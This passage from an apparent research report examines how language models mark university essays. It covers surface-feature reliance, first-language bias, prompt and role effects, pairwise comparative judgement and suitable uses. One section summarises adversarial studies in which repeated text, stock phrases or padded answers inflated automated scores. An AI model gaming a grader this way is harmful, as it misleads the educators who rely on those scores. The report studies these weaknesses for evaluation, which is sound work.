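The scoring criteria differ as well. Favero and colleagues sorted the criteria of 29 essay sets according to a theory of argument quality, and a criterion could count in more than one category. On average, 86% of a set's criteria concerned rhetorical effectiveness, which includes grammar, vocabulary and organisation, and only 5% concerned whether the reasoning was sound. A model could therefore rank language-test essays well mainly by judging the English. Judging the English would be much less useful in a history class where nearly everyone writes fluently and the marks depend on the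 argument and the use of evidence.

Favero and colleagues also excluded essays that depend on external sources, so their review leaves out much ordinary university coursework. Public collections of such work are scarce. *Exposía* (2026) introduced what it describes as the first public set of student research plans (exposés) with human scores.

Nguyen (2026), in *Does Continued Pretraining on a Learner Corpus Improve Automated Essay Scoring*, gave a language model extra training on learners' writing. The model got better at scoring essays from one Cambridge English examination, but the gains did not consistently carry over when it had to score a different English test from a few examples. Moving from language tests to university essays in politics or psychology changes the task far more.

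A narrower range of ability could by itself account for a large drop in correlation. If a model's correlation is 0.58 in a language-test pool, the range restriction formula gives about 0.34 for a group whose human marks have half the spread. The actual correlation for a university course could be lower because the task is harder, or higher because the model is better. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the combined rho of newer models was above 0.58 at Cambridge but below it at the other two universities.

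## What features of an essay do machine marks respond to?

Two markers can put essays in a similar order while judging different things. Suppose one marks only the quality of the argument and the other only the fluency of the prose. If students who argue well also tend to write well, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two qualities, the two sets of marks will also correlate at 0.6. Many pairs of human markers agree no more closely than this, so a researcher who saw only the marks would have no reason to suspect that the second marker had ignored the argument.

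A marker that scores fluency agrees with one that scores argument only while the more fluent essays are also the better argued ones. Among equally fluent essays, it doesn't separate good arguments from bad ones. Students who find out that fluency earns marks can also polish their prose and leave the argument as it was. Rank agreement is therefore weaker evidence of rank validity when a marker relies on a stand-in for quality, which Page called a "prox".

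### Writing features at three universities

For each of their 608 test assignments, Corsi and colleagues measured word count and 32 other features covering vocabulary, readability, sentence structure, cohesion and errors. The human marks correlated reliably with five of the 33 features: the share of uncommon words, two readability scores, and the numbers of grammar and spelling errors. The combined machine mark correlated reliably with 20, and each correlation was in the same direction as the one for the human marks.

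Because many of the features overlap, the researchers condensed them into six components, each a weighted mix of related features. These components and the university together explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined machine marks but only 11.1% of the variation in human marks.

Three components reliably predicted the machine marks, and two of them also predicted the human marks. The table shows how many marks an assignment gains, on average, when it is one standard deviation higher on a component. These figures were calculated for this report from the published coefficients.

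| Component | Human mark | Combined machine mark |
|---|---|---|
| Length and information density | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Richness of vocabulary | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The only clear difference in kind between the models' marks and human marks is in how they relate to sentence complexity. All three models' marks rose with it, though by less than one mark. The estimate for human markers is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to 0.9, so they might reward complex sentences about as much as the models do. A rough direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.04, but it treats several assignments by the same student as independent.

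Otherwise the rewards are similar in size. The percentages differ so much, 38.5% against 11.1%, because machine marks vary much less overall. By this report's estimate, the part of the marks that the components and university predict has a standard deviation of about 3.5 marks for both humans and machines, but human marks vary far more for other reasons than the compressed machine marks do. The percentage is still the relevant figure for ranking, because an essay's place depends on how large each influence is relative to the others.

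Averaging the three models' marks exaggerates the contrast, because it cancels some of their individual quirks and leaves a larger share of the variation for the features to explain. For single models, the features explained 32.0% of the variation for GPT, 32.8% for Claude and 36.5% for Gemini.

The other explanation is noise in the human marks, which no feature of the writing can predict. If the official marks had a reliability of 0.6, the same predictors would explain about 18.5% of the variation in true scores (11.1% divided by 0.6). The single models' marks would then be a little less than twice as predictable as the human marks, instead of about three times. Noise could explain the whole gap only if the reliability were about 0.35 or lower.

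The percentages include differences between the universities' average marks, which alone account for roughly 4% of the variation in human marks and 12% in machine marks. The prompts gave the models some information about these differences by naming the university and giving its usual distribution of grades.

The same figures also limit how much of the agreement between humans and machines could come from surface features. If two sets of marks share the same predictors, the part of their correlation that runs through those predictors can be no larger than:

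√(0.111 × 0.385) = 0.21

The combined mark's rank correlation with the human marks was about 0.47 across all three universities. So more than half of the agreement came from something that the components and university did not capture, possibly the content of the work or aspects of style that the 33 features missed.

Heavier reliance on surface features was not associated with worse ranking either. The combined mark was more strongly related than the human mark to 27 of the 33 features at Cambridge, where rank agreement was highest, but to only 14 at Nottingham, where agreement was lower.

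### Short essays and small mistakes

Mathew and colleagues read the school and language-learner essays whose model and human scores differed most. Many of those with very low human scores were short and underdeveloped but readable, and the models often scored them higher, commenting that they at least addressed the question. Those with top human scores often contained small errors. A grammar checker flagged errors in every one of them, mostly in spelling, and the models tended to mention such errors and give lower scores.

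The researchers suggest that humans forgive minor errors when an essay is well developed, but they say this can't be tested with existing datasets. Length is also hard to separate from quality, because human scores rose steeply with length. Any imperfect marker would appear somewhat generous to the lowest-scored essays, most of which were short. A fairer test would compare essays of different lengths that humans scored alike.

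Some models were stricter about language than others. Mathew and colleagues counted praise and criticism in the models' written feedback and checked which counts best predicted the score. On one set of school essays, the best predictor was criticism of conventions such as spelling for GPT-3.5 and praise for ideas for GPT-4.1. Feedback is imperfect evidence, though, because a model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the score.

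### Does language count for more than content?

*Can AI grade your essays?* used 20 stories by German pupils in Years 7 and 8, based on a Goethe ballad or paintings by Edward Hopper. Teachers and models marked each story on nine criteria and overall. The study then correlated the marks for each criterion with the overall mark, which gives a rough idea of how much each criterion counted towards each marker's overall mark.

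| Criterion | Teachers | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main part of the story | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Plot logic | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Expression and sentence structure | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The researchers warn that models may give surface features of language more weight than content. Their figures support this mainly for spelling. GPT-4's overall marks correlated slightly more strongly with plot logic than the teachers' did, and o1's correlated with the main part as strongly as the teachers' did. The teachers' correlation of 0.61 for spelling comes from 20 stories, so the true value could be from about 0.2 to 0.8. The models also wrote all ten marks in one answer, so an early mark could have influenced the later ones and raised all the correlations.

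Agreement on the separate criteria is better evidence of a weakness in judging content. o1's rho with the teachers was 0.81 for spelling but 0.47 for the main part and 0.13 for the introduction. It also gave plot logic an average of 5.2 out of 6, compared with the teachers' 3.9. Its rho for the overall mark was still 0.74, so it ranked the stories much as the teachers did, even though it disagreed with them about some of the content.

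### Writing to please the machine

Researchers fooled essay-scoring programs long before chatbots existed. In 2002, Powers and colleagues tested e-rater in *Stumping e-rater*. Walsh and Ivan (2026) recount in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* that, in that test, repeating sentences or whole paragraphs could raise a score, and stock phrases such as "on the other hand" had an outsized effect. Perelman made a related criticism in *When "the state of the art" is counting words* (2014). Corsi and colleagues cite Powers and Perelman for the finding that programs could match human marks while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary.

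Some newer systems still have this problem. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025) tested a scorer built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. According to Walsh and Ivan, pasting in a second copy of the same text raised scores by an average of 0.93 on a scale of 1 to 6.

A grader that marks ordinary work accurately can still be fooled. The trained short-answer grader in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) marked real answers almost perfectly. But it accepted 43.5% of fake answers that listed as many plausible responses as possible, before it was retrained to resist such tricks.

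Walsh and Ivan's own results are more reassuring. They altered 545 short answers to questions about workplace and teamwork dilemmas, then had a system based on GPT-5 models rescore them from 1 to 5. The original answers averaged 3.11.

| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Second copy of the answer added | 2.82 |
| Sentence restating the scenario added | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful added | 3.28 |
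| Rewritten in very simple language | 2.89 |
| Rewritten in more complex language | 3.22 |
| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding the answers did not raise their scores, and randomly changing as many as 30% of the characters barely affected the scores. But the system's designers, who work for the company that runs the test, built it to ignore writing quality. Its language models only pick out relevant features of an answer, and a formula fitted to thousands of human scores turns these into a mark. A chatbot given a general instruction to mark like an examiner has no such formula, and a 2,000-word essay has more room for impressive filler than a 54-word answer.

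Students are more likely to ask a chatbot to improve a draft than to paste in a paragraph twice. Corsi and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of UK undergraduates had used generative AI in preparing assessed work. The closest experiment to this kind of revision comes from academic peer review. In *Review Arcade* (2026), a language model revised research papers in response to machine-written reviews, and after ten rounds the machine reviewer's scores had risen by a statistically significant amount. Allowing the model to invent evidence did not increase the scores substantially. The researchers could not easily tell whether the ordinary revisions had improved the papers or only raised their scores. A university would have the same difficulty with an essay that a student had revised using the model that later marked it.

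### First language and other traits

If marks depend on style, they may also depend on who taught the student to write and in what language. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 3 model, trained on 480 marked essays, to score every essay in TOEFL11. The collection has 1,100 essays from each first-language group, and its human scores are public only as low, medium or high bands.

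Within each band, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish got higher machine scores than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale of 0 to 5, the European group's average lead was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. The model moved 52% of the European group's low-band essays into a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's. The mix of languages in the training essays does not explain the gap, because Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of them, yet Korean speakers scored below average for their band and Spanish speakers scored above it.

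Gayed gives two possible explanations. The model may reward features of style that are common among writers with certain first languages, or the European group's essays may be better within each broad band. The second must be part of the explanation, because human scorers placed 43% of the European group's essays in the high band, compared with 22% of the East Asian group's, and a group with a higher overall average will usually have a higher average within each band too. Noise in the human scores adds to the effect, because an essay with a low score is more likely to be better than its score suggests if it comes from the stronger group.

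A rough calculation for this report assumes that scores follow bell curves and that the human scores have a reliability of 0.8. Under these assumptions, even a perfect judge would show gaps of about 0.12, 0.17 and 0.23 points in the low, medium and high bands. That is over half of the observed gap in the low and medium bands and about three quarters in the high band. The remainder is consistent with bias, but its size depends on the assumptions.

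Such a gap affects ranking. Scores averaged 0.55 standard deviations above the band mean for German speakers and 0.34 below it for Korean speakers. If the scores follow bell curves, the model would rank a German speaker's essay above a Korean speaker's from the same band about 73% of the time.

General models can also infer a writer's background from the text alone. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o about 5,600 essays by American pupils. In separate sessions, they asked it to score each essay and to guess the writer's gender and whether English was their first language. It guessed the writer's gender for only 4% to 14% of essays, depending on the topic, and gender had little relation to scoring errors.

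The model almost always guessed the pupils' language background and was right 75% to 87% of the time. About 90% of the pupils were native speakers, so guessing "native" every time would have been right more often on five of the six topics.

Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o made larger scoring errors for writers it correctly identified as non-native. They do not show that recognising the writer's background caused the errors. The essays easiest to identify as non-native probably also contain the most unusual phrasing, which could affect the score directly. Larger errors also do not necessarily mean lower marks.

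Other evidence is mixed. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, found that both language models and a traditional scoring program scored essays by English learners differently from human scorers, and that the traditional program differed more overall. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4's bias did not vary significantly by gender or first language. These studies used school essays and language tests, where command of English is often part of what the mark should measure. A penalty for unidiomatic but clear English would be harder to defend in a politics or psychology essay.

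### Human markers reward fluency too

A defender of machine marking can reply that human markers favour the same features. Length was the strongest predictor of human marks in Corsi and colleagues' study, and richer vocabulary also predicted higher marks. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which spelling errors made a large difference to trained raters' scores. Some markers in Gibbs's department also gave writing and referencing more weight than content. Many marking criteria legitimately include clear prose, and longer essays often contain more evidence.

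The reply is a good answer to the charge that machines reward the wrong things and humans the right ones, but a less convincing defence of machine rankings. Even after a generous allowance for noise, surface features explain more of the variation in machine marks than in human marks, so they have more influence on how machines rank essays. Human markers also differ in their preferences, which partly cancel out over a degree. A university that used one model throughout would apply the same preferences to every essay. Adding a second model might not help, since all three models in Corsi and colleagues' study favoured complex sentences.

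Students can also show a chatbot twenty drafts and see which changes raise the mark, which few could do with a lecturer. As writing tools improve everyone's prose, fluency will become less useful for telling strong essays from weak ones. Corsi and colleagues expect a marker that relies on style to be least able to separate the polished essays it would increasingly have to mark.

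## Can other instructions or methods put essays in a better order?

Adding a fixed number to every essay's mark can correct marks that are too low, but it doesn't change the order of the essays. A better order requires a different prompt, task or model. In experiments on school essays and language tests, models ranked essays much better when they chose the better essay in each pair than when they gave each essay a mark. Rewording the prompt has had smaller and less consistent effects, and most experiments on prompts have measured closeness to human marks but not order.

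### Does it help to tell a model that it is an expert?

Researchers usually give the expert-marker role to every model in every condition, so their results can't show what effect it has. Yeadon and colleagues did this at Durham, and all 27 prompts that Corsi and colleagues compared open with the same line about an experienced examiner. In *Automating Constructive Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT had the role of a professional grader both with and without marked examples. The researchers chose this role because of a general recommendation from 2021, not a test on marking.

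Few studies have directly tested whether other instructions or methods put essays in a better order. In the most relevant one, *PEMUTA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had five models mark 60 computer science theses from a Chinese university on a scale of 0 to 10. Their prompt asked for marks on six criteria before the overall mark and included two marked theses as examples. In one version they also told the model that it was a university professor responsible for evaluating undergraduate theses.

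| Model | Pearson correlation, no role | Pearson correlation, professor role | Mean absolute error, no role | Mean absolute error, professor role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

With the role, the correlation with the human marks rose for all five models, by about 0.10 on average, but the average error hardly changed. The error had little room to change because the human marks had a standard deviation of only 0.43. Giving every thesis the average mark would have produced an error of about 0.34, the same as every model had without the role.

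The gains in correlation could still be due to chance. The researchers left the example theses out of the results, so each correlation is based on 57 theses. If a model's marks with and without the role correlated at 0.7 (an invented figure), a gain of 0.10 would have a margin of error of about 0.19, by this report's calculation. The five gains are also not independent evidence, because all the models marked the same theses and were compared with the same human marks.

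Another result from the study suggests that these correlations are unstable. When the researchers added a third marked thesis to the prompt, Qwen-Plus's correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.25 and Qwen2.5-14B's rose from 0.39 to 0.61. There is no obvious reason why one more example would harm one model and help another so much.

The other direct test used far more essays but an older and smaller model. Stahl, Nehring and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, had Mistral-7B score the ASAP school essays with a plain prompt and with three roles. Quadratic weighted kappa averaged 0.480 without a role, 0.508 for a teacher's assistant, 0.509 for an educational researcher and 0.477 for a creative writing mentor. None of the roles was an expert examiner, and the prompts with roles also had differently worded headings around the essay.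 Kappa depends on the level and spread of the marks as well as their order, so the small gains could have come entirely from marks closer to the human average.

Research on other tasks gives no reason to expect a large or dependable benefit from giving the model an examiner role. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert roles usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in the expert's description could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), which compared 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions, also describes the benefits as conditional. A short examiner role is probably harmless, but whether it improves the ranking of university essays is largely unknown.

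### Twenty-seven prompts

Corsi and colleagues kept the role fixed and varied three other parts of the prompt, with three options for each:

- The rubric could be absent, condensed to one line for each grade, or given in full.
- The advice on the use of the scale could be absent, could give the usual distribution of grades, or could give that distribution with a warning that language models tend to compress marks.
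- The scoring strategy could be to give a mark directly, to judge the criteria one by one first, or to choose a degree band and then a mark within it.

These options combine to make 27 prompts. Each of the three models marked the 153 calibration assignments with every prompt. The main comparisons used the 146 assignments that had a mark from every model and prompt combination. The table shows how three changes affected the mean absolute error, averaged over the other options. A positive number means larger errors.

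| Change to the prompt | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric instead of none | +0.06 | +1.26 | +0.02 |
| Grade distribution instead of no advice | −0.46 | −0.48 | +0.01 |
| Warning about compression added to the distribution | +0.21 | +0.25 | +0.04 |

The full rubric helped no model and made Gemini's errors significantly larger. The grade distribution helped Claude and Gemini. It didn't change the size of GPT's errors, but it lowered GPT's marks, which were already too low, by 0.9 on average. The warning about compression helped no model and made Claude's errors significantly larger.

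GPT's best prompt included the warning, but GPT's marks still rose by only 0.25 for each extra mark the human markers gave in the main test, the lowest slope of the three. Even a more effective warning might not have improved the ranking. If a model responded by moving all its marks proportionally further from their average, the essays would stay in the same order, as they do when an exams office stretches the marks afterwards.

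The best prompt was different for each model. Claude and Gemini both did best with the grade distribution and no rubric, but Claude did best when it chose a degree band first and Gemini when it judged each criterion separately. GPT did best when it used the condensed rubric and judged each criterion separately. GPT was the least sensitive to wording, with root mean squared errors between 8.8 and 9.5 marks across the 27 prompts, while Gemini's ranged from 8.6 to 11.9.

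These results all concern the size of errors. Corsi and colleagues did not report how well each prompt ranked the assignments, and the size of errors can be a poor guide to ranking. Claude's root mean squared error was at least 10.4 with every prompt. Giving every assignment its university's average mark would have produced an error of about 9.9 on the full collection, by this report's calculation. Yet Claude had the highest rank correlation of the three models in the main test. The researchers have published the marks from every prompt, so anyone could calculate which prompts ranked the work best.

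### Why a local winner may be luck

Corsi and colleagues tested what would happen if each university tried several prompts on its own calibration assignments and kept the best one, as a department might do with its old essays. Cambridge had 27 of these assignments, Manchester Metropolitan 87 and Nottingham 32. The best prompt for a single university matched the one chosen on all the assignments together in only two of nine cases. Gemini's best prompt overall ranked 18th out of 27 prompts at Cambridge, where the best one included the full rubric.

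The universities may really need different prompts, but samples this small would show similar differences even if they didn't. Claude's average error fell by 0.46 marks when it was given the grade distribution. The published test implies that this improvement had a standard deviation of about 1.8 marks across assignments. The margin of error for all 146 assignments is therefore about 0.3 marks, so the improvement is clear. For 27 assignments it would be about 0.7 marks, and the same improvement could easily disappear or look twice as large.

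Choosing the best of many prompts adds to the problem. If all 27 prompts were equally good and their results differed only through random noise of this size, the one with the best result would still seem better than the average prompt. By a rough calculation for this report, this false advantage would be about half a mark on 27 assignments and about a quarter of a mark on 87.

The order of the 27 prompts also varied between universities. For a given model, the rank correlation between two universities' orders ranged from −0.61 to 0.53, with a median of about zero. A department choosing its own prompt therefore needs either more marked work than most single courses produce in a year or a shortlist of two or three substantially different prompts.

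### How comparative judgement works

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two essays and decides which is better, without consulting a scale. A statistical model then turns many such decisions, often by several judges, into a score for each essay. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, and schools already use it with human judges.

The usual statistical model is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. It gives each essay a score s, and the chance that essay A beats essay B depends only on the difference between their scores:

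chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal scores give each essay a 50% chance. A computer finds the scores that make the observed decisions most likely.

Take three essays, A, B and C, and suppose that judges compare each pair 15 times:

| Pair | Result | Odds of the winner | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 10, B wins 5 | 2 to 1 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| B and C | B wins 10, C wins 5 | 2 to 1 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
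| A and C | A wins 12, C wins 3 | 4 to 1 | ln 4 = 1.39 |

If C's score is set at 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.39. These scores fit all three results exactly, because the two smaller differences add up to the larger one. Real decisions can rarely be fitted exactly, so the computer finds the scores that fit them best overall.

The scores would have been the same if judges hadn't compared A with C, because they had compared both with B. Judges therefore don't need to see every pair. Sixty essays make 1,770 pairs, and a fraction of them can be enough. Some software saves more time by choosing pairs that are likely to be close in quality, according to a review of writing assessment by the SQA, Scotland's examinations body.

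Comparative judgement scores put essays in order but don't determine their marks. Suppose B's score is halfway between A's and C's. If A deserves 70 and C deserves 50, B gets 60, but if A deserves 64 and C deserves 58, B gets 61. The comparisons fit both sets of marks equally well. They also can't establish where a 2:1 begins, so somebody has to mark at least two of the essays in the ordinary way, and preferably more.

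### Language models as judges of pairs

Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, compared this method with ordinary marking on two public collections, the ASAP school essays and the TOEFL11 language-test essays. They drew 5,000 random pairs and asked a model to act as an English teacher and choose the better essay in each. Models sometimes favour whichever essay comes first, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and counted contradictory answers as a tie.

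RankNet, a small neural network based on the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, turned the choices into scores. It also takes in a numerical summary of each essay's text, so it can give similar scores to similar essays. It needed fewer comparisons than the Bradley-Terry model to reach the same agreement with human scores.

The table gives Spearman's rho with the human scores for three methods. In the first, the model gave each essay one mark. In the second, it scored several traits separately and a program combined the scores. In the third, it compared essays in pairs.

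| Model | ASAP, one mark | ASAP, traits | ASAP, pairs | TOEFL11, one mark | TOEFL11, traits | TOEFL11, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.488 | 0.571 | 0.719 | 0.148 | 0.669 | 0.579 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.162 | 0.445 | 0.700 | 0.193 | 0.604 | 0.656 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.245 | 0.574 | 0.728 | 0.012 | 0.653 | 0.712 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.536 | 0.580 | 0.705 | 0.164 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| GPT-4o | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.732 | 0.285 | 0.695 | 0.730 |

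These large improvements in ranking come from tests on about 1,300 ASAP essays and 1,100 TOEFL11 essays. For GPT-4o on ASAP, comparing essays in pairs raised rho from 0.585 to 0.732, while scoring traits separately made almost no difference. On TOEFL11, trait scores alone produced most of GPT-4o's gain, probably because single marks bunch together and leave many ties, which combining several scores breaks up.

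Some of the gain from comparing essays in pairs may come from additional processing and information rather than from the comparison itself. Each essay went through the model at least fifteen times on average when paired, but only once for a single mark, and RankNet had extra information from the text.

Reviews can also make the method look better than it is by choosing the most dramatic result. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) illustrates the benefit of comparing essays in pairs with a rise in kappa from 0.021 to 0.633. That result came from Llama-3.1-8B on TOEFL11, where the model's marks for single essays had almost no relation to the human scores. GPT-4o's kappa on the same essays rose less, from 0.238 to 0.645.

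Shibata and Miyamura did not report average errors, so their study shows that the order of the essays improved but does not directly show that the marks came closer to human marks. To produce marks, they gave the lowest-scoring essay the bottom mark on the scale and the highest-scoring essay the top mark, then spaced the others between them. This is reasonable for school essays that cover the whole scale, but in a university class whose marks run from 52 to 75, it would give the weakest essay 0 and the strongest 100. They acknowledge that marks can be inaccurate when very weak or very strong essays are missing, although the ranking is unaffected.

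The correlations would probably also be lower in such a class. By the range restriction formula, a correlation of 0.73 falls to about 0.47 when the human marks have half the spread, and one of 0.585 falls to about 0.34. Comparing essays in pairs would keep most of its advantage, but the ranking would still be far from dependable. Pairwise comparison also can't remove a preference that a model applies consistently. If a model favours complex sentences, it will do so across pairs, and this will affect the final scale.

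### The company that sells AI comparisons

No More Marking, a British company, sells comparative judgement to schools and now offers language models as judges. Its results are useful because of their scale, but it has a commercial interest in them. The company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that it first asked models to mark each piece of writing. The models made baffling errors, and their marks often differed from the human consensus. Agreement was much better, according to the company, once it had the models compare pieces in pairs.

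One of its trials covered writing about the environment by 5,251 Year 7 pupils at 44 secondary schools, according to Schools Week. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Daisy Christodoulou and Chris Wheadon, two of the company's leaders, report that its AI judges agree with human judges on 82% to 83% of pairs of creative writing pieces. Two humans agree on about 85%. The Research Schools Network reports lower agreement, 77%, in a history trial.

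These percentages look higher than the correlations elsewhere partly because guessing would match a human's choice on about half the pairs. If the pairs are random and quality follows a bell curve, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89, 82.5% to 0.85 and 77% to 0.75. Two university markers whose marks correlate at 0.6 would agree on about 70% of random pairs. These conversions are this report's own calculations, and they would change if the software chose pairs that were unusually close or far apart in quality.

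Even after conversion, the company's figures are better than those from any of the university essay trials. The pupils' writing probably varied more in quality than the university essays, since a Year 7 intake includes pupils who struggle to write a paragraph. The lower figure for history suggests that subject content makes the task harder, although one trial can't establish that. The company also recommends that humans make 10% of the judgements, so that a person sees every piece of writing twice.

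None of these tests used university essays on an academic subject. A university could easily run such a trial by having the same model mark a set of essays and also compare them in pairs.

### Training a scorer on local marks

A third approach is to fit a scoring program to essays that local markers have already marked, as Page did in the 1960s. Shibata and Miyamura compared their method with several trained systems on ASAP. The figures are average kappas.

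| System | Marked essays used for training | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| NPCR | 90% of the essays on the same question | 0.792 |
| RoBERTa | 90% of the essays on the same question | 0.743 |
| BERT | 90% of the essays on the same question | 0.740 |
| PAES | Essays on the seven other questions | 0.678 |
| PMAES | Essays on the seven other questions | 0.658 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with pairs | None | 0.670 |

Training on the same question gave the best results. Stahl and colleagues report a similar kappa of 0.794 for R²BERT, another fully trained system, and 0.540 for Mistral-7B with one marked example in the prompt. A kappa of 0.79 means the Pearson correlation is at least 0.79, so the best trained systems must have ranked the essays well.

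Trained scorers' advantage in ranking over comparing essays in pairs may be smaller than it looks from the kappas. Trained scorers learn the level and spread of the human marks, which raises kappa even if the ranking stays the same. With pairs, Llama-3.1-8B had a rho of 0.728 but a kappa of only 0.670, so part of its shortfall probably came from the rule for converting scores into marks.

Few university courses have enough marked essays for this kind of training. Ninety per cent of the ASAP essays on one question is about 650 to 1,620 essays, depending on the question. Corsi and colleagues collected an average of fewer than nine assignments per question. Training on other questions needs no marks for the new one, but PAES and PMAES each learned from more than 11,000 marked essays and did only about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did by comparing essays in pairs, without any human marks.

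Smaller training sets can be enough for simpler systems. Page fitted thirty weights to 138 essays, and Gayed trained a version of Gemma 3 on 480. Corsi and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Mizumoto and Eguchi in which adding measured features of the writing raised a GPT model's kappa on TOEFL11 from 0.39 to 0.62.

Putting a few marked essays in the prompt is much cheaper than training, but it is unclear whether this improves the order. At Durham, marked examples brought the marks closer to the human average without improving the order. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two marked theses reduced the error and raised the correlations by 0.07 to 0.12, gains small enough to be due to chance. Corsi and colleagues warn that the choice of examples, and even their order in the prompt, can greatly change a model's accuracy.

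### Do newer models rank essays better?

The evidence so far shows no steady improvement from one generation of models to the next. GPT-5 mini agreed less with human markers than the older GPT-4.1 did on public essays, and GPT-5.1's marks were no closer than GPT-4o's to those of bioscience lecturers. OpenAI's o1 ranked German pupils' stories well, but there were only 20 of them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, had a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.29 for DeepSeek-V3. With 57 theses, chance could explain that difference too.

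The method has so far mattered more than the model. In Shibata and Miyamura's tests on ASAP, Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, had a rho of 0.700 when it compared essays in pairs, while GPT-4o had 0.585 when it gave single marks. All five models were within about 0.03 of one another when they compared pairs. A better model still improved consistency. When the order of the essays was reversed, GPT-4o gave contradictory answers on 10% of ASAP pairs and Mistral-7B on 43%.

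Corsi and colleagues used the newest models of any university trial described here, in March 2026. None of the trials tested a model released since the middle of that year, so they can't rule out a recent improvement. Corsi and colleagues compared only three models, each from a different company, so their results can't show whether any company's models had improved.

A fair test would give an old model and a new one the same essays and prompt, and it would need quite a large sample. Suppose the old model's true correlation with the human marks is 0.4, the new model's is 0.5, and the two models' marks correlate with each other at 0.8. By this report's calculation, the test would need about 250 essays to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. With 60 essays, the chance would be only about 30%.

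## Which uses of machine marking do the evidence and the rules support?

Universities could use a language model to mark essays alone, act as a second marker, check human marks, give students practice marks, or draft written feedback. The evidence is strongest for drafting feedback and gives some support for checking human marks. It doesn't support using a model as the only marker of university essays.

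| Use | Needs the right order? | Needs the right level? |
|---|---|---|
| Sole marker | Yes | Yes |
| Second marker, averaged with a human | Yes | Yes, after correction |
| Check on human marks | Roughly | Roughly, after correction |
| Practice mark | Only between drafts | Yes |
| Written feedback | No | No |

### Marking alone or beside a human

A sole marker determines a student's degree band and rank, so its marks must be at the right level and in the right order. At the three universities in the psychology study, the combined machine mark matched the human band for 35% to 63% of assignments, which OpRaise calls too low for any use in marking. Two human markers might not agree much more often. By this report's calculation, they would give the same band to only about half of the essays if their marks averaged 65, had the same spread as Cambridge's and correlated at 0.6.

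A stronger objection to using a model as the sole marker is that nobody would catch its mistakes. Williamson explains in *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, that this use needs stronger evidence than using a model only to check human marks. The evidence also has to come from the type of assessment and students the model will be used for.

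Averaging a machine's marks with a human's is worthwhile only if the machine adds information about how the essays rank. If single human markers correlate with each other at 0.6, averaging in a second human raises the correlation with the true scores from 0.77 to 0.87. Averaging in the combined machine mark would raise it to about 0.82, if the machine's errors were unrelated to the human's. These estimates, made for this report, suggest that the machine would help about half as much as a second human. But the combined mark was nearly 12 marks too low for Firsts, so a plain average would lower their marks by about six and turn many into 2:1s.

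A model can check human marks by marking each essay independently, with another person reviewing any essay where the two marks differ widely. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes quality assurance and training new markers as promising uses. A team from Passau compared GPT with trained markers on 300 free-text answers in macroeconomics and considers AI suitable as a "critical second examiner", according to the German science news service idw.

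A fixed threshold would work badly for essays because of compression. With a limit of ten marks, the typical First would need a review even if its human mark were right. The gaps are also less informative than they seem. Under the assumptions used for averaging, the gap between the two marks would correlate with the human marker's error at about 0.71. Comparing every human mark with one fixed mark would give 0.63, because unusually high or low marks are more likely to contain errors.

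### Why the human should mark first

Williamson warns that people who review machine marks may accept them uncritically, and that reviewing every response in full makes marking no more efficient. If the human and the machine mark separately, the machine's mark can't influence the human's judgement.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this influence with a randomised experiment. They gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark and said the mark came from either a human or an AI. Some teachers saw a mark that was too harsh, and others saw one that was too generous.

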